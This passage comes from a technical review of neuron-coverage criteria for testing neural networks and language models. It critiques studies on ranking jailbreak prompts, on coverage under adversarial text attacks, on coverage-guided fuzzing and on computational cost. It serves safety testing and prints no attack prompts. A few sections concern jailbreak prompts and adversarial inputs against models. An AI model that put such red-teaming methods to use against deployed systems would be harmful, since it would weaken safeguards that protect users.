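To prioritise tests, Zhou and colleagues measured how much each query added to the coverage achieved by the 1,500 ordinary queries. They treated a query as important if it added more than the average paraphrase and as redundant otherwise.

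| Model | Paraphrases judged redundant | Jailbreaks judged important | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-125M | 91.6% | 77.6% | 84.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 83.4% | 97.8% | 90.6% |
| Pythia-12B | 72.6% | 94.6% | 83.6% |

Zhou and colleagues had created only 500 paraphrases, so they apparently tested the rule on the same paraphrases that set its threshold. A safety tester would also usually know which prompts are jailbreaks and want to find those that succeed, but this experiment doesn't test whether coverage can rank successful jailbreaks above failed ones. They also report preliminary evidence that coverage can help generate test prompts.

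### Adversarial texts against harmless changes

Ren and colleagues included a control that the *DeepGauge* experiments lacked, a set of altered inputs that cause no errors. Their classification tasks were sorting news, judging the sentiment of film reviews, recognising duplicate questions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They also tested translation and summarisation. They list six models and report the main results for BERT, Llama-2 and T5, one for each type of transformer. BERT has only an encoder, which reads a whole text at once. Llama-2 has only a decoder, which generates text token by token, and T5 has both.

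For each classification task, the researchers started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly, split equally among the classes. They made adversarial versions with DeepWordBug, which changes characters, TextFooler, which changes words, and TextBugger, which does both. For translation and summarisation, they used the Morpheus and Seq2Sick attacks.

The table shows classification coverage for the original texts, then the lowest and highest coverage after adding adversarial texts from each of the three attacks in turn. KMNC divides the range of values each neuron took on the training data into sections and counts the sections that the tests reach, while NBC and SNAC count the neurons that the tests push outside that range. NLC+ is a version of NLC that ignores any text that would lower the score.

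| Criterion | Llama-2 | BERT | T5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.25 | 0.966 → 0.967–0.968 | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.991 → 0.992 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 0.603 → 0.606–0.616 | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.970 → 0.972–0.976 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 0.371 → 0.401–0.417 | 0.830 → 0.852–0.864 | 0.701 → 0.727–0.732 |
| KMNC, 10 sections | 0.989 → 0.993–0.995 | 0.996 → 0.998 | 0.987 → 0.992–0.994 |
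| KMNC, 100 sections | 0.875 → 0.906–0.921 | 0.930 → 0.954–0.960 | 0.873 → 0.909–0.918 |
| NBC | 0.450 → 0.616–0.675 | 0.496 → 0.657–0.704 | 0.497 → 0.663–0.693 |
| SNAC | 0.451 → 0.620–0.680 | 0.499 → 0.659–0.704 | 0.498 → 0.667–0.702 |
| NLC | 0.180 → 0.162–0.177 | 0.193 → 0.176–0.185 | 0.188 → 0.154–0.167 |
| NLC+ | 0.660 → 0.654–0.702 | 0.672 → 0.655–0.707 | 0.479 → 0.480–0.498 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.017 → 0.023–0.025 | 0.027 → 0.035–0.039 | 0.019 → 0.024–0.027 |

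At a threshold of 0.25, ordinary texts cover all of BERT's neurons, so adversarial texts can't increase coverage. NLC fell every time, which its formula allows. NLC+ sometimes fell too. This can't happen if the original texts always run first, so the order of the texts must have differed between measurements.

SNAC and NBC rose the most, but the larger test suite could explain this. If Ren and colleagues measured the training ranges on 5,000 similar texts, the chance calculation applied earlier to *DeepGauge* gives a SNAC of about 50% for the original tests and 67% after adding 5,000 more ordinary texts. Both figures are close to those in the table.

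As a control, Ren and colleagues changed characters or words without changing the model's answer. In one question pair, changing "How" to "Htow" was harmless, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made the model wrongly judge the two questions equivalent. The next table shows the increase in coverage in percentage points, first from harmless texts and then from adversarial ones.

| Criterion | Decoder-only | Encoder-only | Encoder-decoder |
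| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.25 | 0.2; 0.2 | 0; 0 | 0; 0.1 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9; 4.1 | 2.4; 2.6 | 2.8; 3.0 |
| KMNC, 100 sections | 3.8; 4.2 | 2.8; 2.9 | 4.2; 4.4 |
| NBC | 21.6; 22.1 | 19.3; 19.8 | 20.8; 19.9 |
| SNAC | 21.8; 22.6 | 19.4; 20.1 | 20.6; 20.9 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1; 0.6 | 0.7; 1.0 | 0.5; 0.6 |

Almost all of the increase in coverage also occurs with harmless changes. The extra coverage from errors is 0.32% in the abstract, but both 0.28% and 0.32% appear in the results section. The lower figure follows from the paper's stated totals, 2.757 for harmless texts and 2.849 for adversarial ones. However, the printed increases for all the criteria add up to 1.520 and 1.596, which gives an average difference of 0.23 percentage points and supports the same conclusion.

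The difference is small but probably not due to chance for most criteria. In repeated samples, adversarial texts raised SNAC and causality-aware coverage significantly more than harmless ones for all three types of model. The p-value of 0.064 for NBC on the encoder-decoder model looks wrong, because it is for a larger adversarial increase, but the harmless texts had the larger increase.

Even the small difference may come from the number of altered words rather than from the errors. An attack can keep changing words until the model's answer changes, so adversarial texts may contain more altered words than harmless texts do. Ren and colleagues matched the kind of change but don't report the number of altered words. On the other hand, averaging over tokens may have hidden a stronger response at the altered words.

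### Variety of texts and classes

Ren and colleagues also tested whether coverage reflects variety. They compared the original 5,000 texts with two sets of slightly altered copies of a few originals, one set also containing 5,000 texts and the other larger. Their formula gives the number of copied originals as 10% of the texts, but their explanation gives it as 100. They assumed that coverage should rank the original texts first, the larger set of copies second and the smaller set last.

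Coverage followed this order in 26 of 33 classification cases and 18 of 22 generation cases, or 44 of 55 in total, though the paper reports 44 of 56. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues dispute such rankings in their critique of NLC.

The second half of the ranking mainly reflects size, because both sets of copies come from the same small number of originals. The paper describes the larger set as less diverse than the smaller one in one place and more diverse in another. Comparing the original texts with the larger set of copies is more informative, because the original texts are more varied but fewer. They scored higher in 51 of 55 cases. NLC scored them higher in all five of its cases, although it followed the full ranking in only one.

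To test the effect of class balance, they compared coverage on 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from the same class, and 5,000 texts split between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. On BERT, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 59.0% to 67.5% when the single-class set doubled in size, and was 83.0% for the two-class set. The last two sets are the same size, so this is good evidence that coverage responds to variety as well as size. However, when the classes are known, a tester can count them without measuring coverage.

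### Coverage as a guide for altering texts

In their last experiment, Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 altered texts from 1,000 originals by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The guided versions kept a text for further alteration if it raised coverage. For translation and summarisation, the table shows the fall in BLEU, which measures how closely the output matches a reference text.

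| Guidance | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 | Extra time | Fall in BLEU | Extra time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,589 | – | 7.11% | – |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 s | 7.56% | 2,146 s |
| NBC | 1,815 | 115 s | 7.94% | 2,990 s |
| SNAC | 1,801 | 157 s | 7.61% | 3,841 s |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 s | 10.65% | 7,702 s |

With all three criteria, the adversarial share rose from 15.89% to 20.45% in the table, an increase of 4.56 percentage points. The introduction gives the increase as 3.35%. Neuron coverage alone added 0.15 points, which could easily be due to chance.

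The unguided version altered only the original texts, so changes could accumulate only in the guided version. The same problem may have affected TensorFuzz's comparison with random search. Combining the three criteria may also have helped because it let more changes accumulate, since a rise in any one criterion was enough to keep a text. After several rounds of synonyms and repetition, a text's meaning may change, in which case a different answer isn't necessarily an error.

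### Detecting a kind of query and judging a test suite

Zhou and colleagues report high detection accuracy, while Ren and colleagues report a tiny difference between errors and noise. These results are compatible because they concern different tasks. A detector is trained on labelled examples to distinguish two kinds of query and then classifies each query separately, whereas a coverage criterion uses no labels and measures only what a query adds to the rest of the suite.

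Suppose each ordinary query activates one of a model's three neurons and each jailbreak activates all three. A detector that counts active neurons would separate jailbreaks from ordinary queries perfectly. But three ordinary queries that each activate a different neuron already bring neuron coverage to 100%, so adding jailbreaks cannot raise it.

Zhou and colleagues compared jailbreaks with ordinary queries, which differed in subject and format as well as in intended effect. Ren and colleagues instead compared altered versions of the same texts, so the main difference was whether the model made an error.

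Wei and colleagues' results help separate these explanations. They started with harmful requests from SorryBench, a safety benchmark, and added equal numbers of four kinds of prompt. The table shows the average rise in coverage on three chat models with about seven billion parameters each, for five neuron-level criteria and the six criteria they propose.

| Prompts added | Neuron-level criteria | Proposed criteria |
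| --- | --- | --- |
| More harmful requests | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Paraphrases of requests already included | 7.8% | 1.7% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 21.6% | 0.8% |

Harmless prompts raised neuron-level coverage more than twice as much as successful jailbreaks did. On a second benchmark, ORBench, harmless prompts raised it by 43.3% and successful jailbreaks by 12.9%. Zhou and colleagues started with a suite of ordinary queries, so jailbreaks were the unfamiliar addition, while here the roles are reversed. In both experiments, coverage rose most for the prompts that differed most from those already in the suite. Successful jailbreaks raised coverage barely more than other harmful requests did, which is consistent with Ren and colleagues' control.

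To make coverage less sensitive to irrelevant variety, Wei and colleagues run the model on 100 harmful requests and find the 64 directions in which its internal activations vary most. They then measure coverage only along those directions, which is why harmless prompts add so little coverage. The score therefore depends on which harms the 100 requests represent, and a test suite could score well while omitting a kind of harm absent from those requests.

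## What the criteria demand and what they cost to compute

For large language models, computation and memory requirements determine which criteria a tester can use. Ren and colleagues left top-k, sign-sign, combinatorial and path coverage out of their experiments mainly because these need too much computation or memory on transformers. They compared the requirements of the criteria as formulas and measured running times only for the three least demanding, which they used to guide how they altered texts. Measured times depend on the implementation as well as the criterion.

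### What each criterion counts and stores

Combinatorial coverage comes from a software-testing method that tries every combination of a few settings at a time. For every group of t neurons in a layer, combinatorial coverage requires tests that produce all 2ᵗ combinations of on and off. Path coverage requires the same for every group made up of one neuron from each of k consecutive layers.

The three hidden neurons of the two-pixel network form three pairs, and each pair has four on/off combinations, for twelve in total. The two images that gave full neuron coverage produce only six of them. One of the missing six, with h2 and h3 both on, is impossible.

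The table mostly follows Ren and colleagues' formulas. They left out surprise coverage, so that row follows from the criterion's definition. In the table, s is the number of tests, r the number of training inputs, m the number of neurons in the network and n the number of neurons in a layer.

| Criterion | Unit covered | What it stores | Work after running the tests | Training data | Has a maximum | Never falls |
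| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron coverage | neuron | one flag per neuron | s · m | no | yes | yes |
| KMNC | section of a neuron's range | k flags and two limits per neuron | s · k · m + r · m | yes | yes | yes |
| SNAC, NBC | neuron outside its range | two limits and one or two flags per neuron | s · m or 2 · s · m, + r · m | yes | yes | yes |
| Top-k | neuron among the k most active | one flag per neuron | s · n · log n per layer | no | yes | yes |
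| Surprise coverage | level of surprise | training traces, one flag per bucket | up to s · r · n | yes | yes, if U is fixed | yes, if U is fixed |
| NLC | layer | n² covariances per layer | about s · n²/2 per layer | optional | no | no |
| Causality-aware | link between neurons | n² covariances per chosen layer | as NLC, plus a statistical test per link | no | yes | not guaranteed |
| Sign-sign | pair in adjacent layers | one flag per pair | s · (s − 1) · m² | no | yes | yes |
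| Combinatorial | group of t neurons in a layer | 2ᵗ flags per group | s · t per group | no | yes | yes |
| Path | one neuron from each of k layers | 2ᵏ flags per path | s · k per path | no | yes | yes |

Neuron coverage needs one comparison per neuron and test. SNAC also needs one and NBC needs two, after a pass over the training data to find each neuron's activation range. Top-k coverage sorts the activations in each layer, which adds a factor logarithmic in the layer's width. NLC multiplies the activations of every pair of neurons in a layer, so doubling the layer's width quadruples the work.

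The factor k in the KMNC row comes from checking all k sections to find the one a value falls in. The program can avoid this by subtracting the lower limit from the value and dividing by the section width, which gives the section's number directly, whatever k is.

None of these criteria needs gradients to measure coverage, although many tools use gradients to increase coverage. Importance-driven coverage and the path criterion from *NPC* do need a backward pass through the network to find the neurons that contributed most to a decision, and Ren and colleagues excluded both for that reason.

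### One layer of 4,096 neurons

Many layers in Llama-2-7B have 4,096 neurons. The table gives the storage for one such layer, counting one bit per flag and four bytes per number. Sign-sign coverage needs two layers of this size, and the path example needs three.

| Criterion | Entries | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron coverage | 4,096 flags | 0.5 kB |
| KMNC, k = 100 | 417,792 flags and limits | 84 kB |
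| NLC | 16.8 million numbers | 67 MB |
| Sign-sign | 16.8 million flags | 2 MB |
| Combinatorial, all pairs | 33.5 million flags | 4 MB |
| Combinatorial, all triples | 92 billion flags | 11 GB |
| Paths through three layers | 550 billion flags | 69 GB |

The count for triples comes from

$$2^3 \binom{4096}{3} = 8 \times \frac{4096 \times 4095 \times 4094}{6} \approx 9.2 \times 10^{10}.$$

Ren and colleagues include the number of tests as a factor in the memory needed for combinatorial coverage. This factor is unnecessary because all the tests can share one set of flags. They also describe combinatorial and path coverage as exponential. Both grow exponentially with the size of the group, but for a fixed group size they grow as a power of the layer's width. For example, doubling the width multiplies the number of triples by about eight.

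Running one input through a fully connected layer from 4,096 neurons to 4,096 others takes 16.8 million multiplications. Updating the covariance matrix takes about half as many, which is tolerable. Recording the state of every triple of neurons takes about 34 billion lookups, or 2,000 times as much work as running the layer.

A tester who only wants the score can estimate it from a sample. Checking 10,000 randomly chosen states gives the coverage of all 92 billion to within about one percentage point. The sample is less useful for guiding a search, because a new test may reach many states outside it.

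### Why sign-sign coverage grows with the square of the test suite

For most criteria, the program processes each test once, updates the flags, and can then discard the test. Sign-sign coverage requires pairs of tests whose activation patterns differ in exactly one neuron of a layer. Any new test might complete a pair with any earlier one, so the program has to store every activation pattern and compare each new one with all of them.

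With s tests there are s(s − 1)/2 pairs, which is 499,500 for 1,000 tests and almost 50 million for 10,000. Ten times as many tests therefore need about a hundred times as many comparisons. Ren and colleagues' formula counts each pair in both orders, but the growth is the same.

The factor of m² per pair overestimates the computation, since a program can reject a pair as soon as it finds a second differing neuron in the earlier layer. DeepConcolic avoids the comparisons by constructing pairs with linear programming, which moves the computation from measuring coverage to generating tests.

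### Measured times, from two hours to six days

Vekariya and colleagues timed fuzzing runs of 15,000 iterations on four image datasets, using one desktop computer with a mid-range graphics card. Besides familiar criteria, they used latent space class dispersion (LSCD), the average distance between the tests' activations and the centre of their class in the training data. They also used a version of surprise coverage based on Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the training activations vary together.

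| Criterion | What the program reads | Average time per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSCD | final layer | 2.1 hours |
| Likelihood-based surprise | final layer | 2.5 hours |
| Mahalanobis surprise | final layer | 2.5 hours |
| Neuron coverage | whole network | 18.6 hours |
| KMNC, k = 1,500 | whole network | 52.5 hours |

The gap was even wider on CIFAR-100 with a VGG-16 network, where the run took 126 minutes with LSCD, 40 hours with neuron coverage and six and a half days with KMNC.

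On CIFAR-100, the search for high KMNC took 74 times as long as the LSCD search but reached a lower KMNC, 75.8% compared with 79.8% for the LSCD search.

But these times don't show that surprise and dispersion are inherently faster to compute than neuron coverage. The faster criteria use only the final layer, which has between 10 and 100 neurons, while the structural ones use the whole network. Neuron coverage of the final layer alone would also be quick. The implementation probably matters too, since neuron coverage on CIFAR-100 took 9.6 seconds per iteration. An iteration may include several mutants, but comparing even millions of activations with a threshold should take a few milliseconds.

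LSCD also differs from what programmers expect of coverage. Because it is an average, it falls when a tester adds ordinary inputs. It also has no maximum, and reached 193 on the traffic-sign dataset. These differences matter less in fuzzing, where the program only compares each mutant with its parent.

The fuzzer's rule for choosing which images to mutate mattered far more than the coverage criterion and hardly affected the running time. Vekariya and colleagues tried a rule that stops choosing an original image once the fuzzer has mutated it or its descendants about 100 times. With this rule, 78% of the original images led to a failure, compared with 65% under DeepHunter's. On CIFAR-100, retraining on the resulting failures raised accuracy on held-out failures by 84 percentage points, compared with 77 for DeepHunter's rule and 24 for TensorFuzz's. Retraining on the failures found with TensorFuzz's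 rule also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 43 points.

### Reading less and running more at once

Measuring fewer layers is the simplest way to reduce computation. Ren and colleagues measured causality-aware coverage on only three layers of each model, because earlier work had found that three were enough. NLC could be measured on the last layer alone. That layer dominates the total, so the score would barely change, and a ten-class network would need a matrix of just 100 entries.

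Output probabilities take even less computation, since the tester already has them. A coverage criterion could divide the range of each class's probability into sections and count the ones that tests reach. *DeepGini* already ranks tests by one minus the sum of the squares of these probabilities. The two-pixel image with probabilities of 52.5% and 47.5% scores 0.499, almost the maximum of 0.5 for two classes. These methods are quick because they ignore what happens inside the network.

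Another option is to keep the criterion and use the hardware better. A classic fuzzer tests one mutant at a time, but a graphics processor can run a hundred inputs in little more time than one. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, 2026) puts a whole batch through every stage of the fuzzing loop together, including mutation and the coverage check. Each item in the batch has its own starting image, its own allowed range for each pixel, and its own label that the network must still give it.

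The baseline was their own fuzzer running one input at a time. The arrows in the table point from this baseline to the batch version.

| Benchmark | Batch size | Mutants per second | Failures recorded | Neuron coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic signs | 14–15 | 80 → 407 | 19,229 → 73,316 | 100% → 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99–100 | 15 → 516 | 14,562 → 60,242 | 57% → 64% |
| TinyImageNet | 199 | 11 → 395 | 16,890 → 23,125 | 59% → 70% |

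The time limit was 60 seconds per network for the batch version and 60 seconds per starting image for the baseline, which came to more than three hours in total on TinyImageNet. A second batch version, which adjusts the step to each pixel's allowed range, recorded up to 9% more failures.

The speed gain is large and believable, but the failure counts probably overstate how many distinct failures the fuzzer found. On traffic signs, it ran on three networks for 60 seconds each at 407.3 mutants per second. That makes 73,314 mutants, almost exactly the number of failures. The same calculation matches the failure counts on the other two benchmarks to within 3%, so apparently nearly every mutant failed. The fuzzer gives a failing image ten times the priority of one that only raises coverage, and a small change to a failing image usually leaves it failing, so many of the recorded failures are probably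 near-copies of one another. Zhang and Sui don't report how many of the starting images led to at least one failure, which would be a better measure.

The baseline's figures are also inconsistent. The paper's comparison over time implies about 40,600 failures on traffic signs after an hour, twice the number in its main results.

Neuron coverage explains little of the difference in failures between the two versions. Both reached 100% coverage on traffic signs, yet one recorded nearly four times as many failures as the other. Half of the mutation rounds used gradient steps, as in PGD, and every run used coverage feedback, so the gradient steps may have produced most of the failures.

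### Failures per hour

A slower criterion has to find enough extra failures to pay for its time. Let a be the time needed to create and run one mutant, and b the extra time for the coverage check. If a share p of mutants fails in a random search and a share q in a guided one, the guided search finds more failures per hour only when

$$\frac{q}{a+b} > \frac{p}{a}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \frac{q}{p} > 1 + \frac{b}{a}.$$

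Wen and colleagues' comparison of feedback signals gives values for p and q. Over all tasks, 6.06% of mutants failed with TensorFuzz's signal and 3.16% with random selection, a ratio of 1.92. The signal therefore finds more failures than random selection in the same time if the check adds less than 92% to the time per mutant. Excluding handwritten arithmetic, where coverage did best, lowers that limit to about 5%.

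Vekariya and colleagues' implementation of KMNC could hardly pass this test. Its CIFAR-100 run took 74 times as long as the LSCD run, and a random search should be at least as fast as LSCD. So even if every mutant in the KMNC run had failed, a random search with a failure rate above 1.4% would have found more failures per hour.

For language models, Ren and colleagues report how long coverage guidance took but not how long random mutation took. The combination of three criteria found 456 more adversarial texts than random mutation did and took 265 seconds longer. If random mutation kept finding new failures at its rate of 15.89%, it would need about 2,870 more texts to find another 456. At more than 11 texts a second, it would find more adversarial texts than the combination in the same time, and that speed seems likely for a small model such as BERT. If the 265 seconds are the total time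 rather than the extra time, random mutation does better still.

Each step of a gradient-based attack needs one forward pass and one backward pass. The backward pass takes about as long as the forward pass because the weights don't change, so ten steps take roughly as long as 20 forward passes. If the attack always succeeds in ten steps, it takes as long per failure as a random search in which 5% of mutants fail, ignoring the time for mutation. When large changes are allowed and failures are common, an attack may therefore be no faster than random search. For small changes to an image, random failures are much rarer, so the attack should be much faster.

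No experiment described here settles the question, because none timed a slow criterion, a fast one, random selection and a plain attack on the same network. Wen and colleagues gave each method the same number of mutants, while Yan and colleagues compared DeepHunter with PGD on the same number of finished images. Vekariya and colleagues fixed the number of iterations and reported failures for each dataset but not for each criterion, so readers can't calculate failures per hour from their results. They also included neither random selection nor an attack. A fair comparison would give every method the same time and the same limits on changing an image. It would also count the starting images that led to a failure, so that a fast fuzzer couldn't score well by finding the same failure thousands of times.
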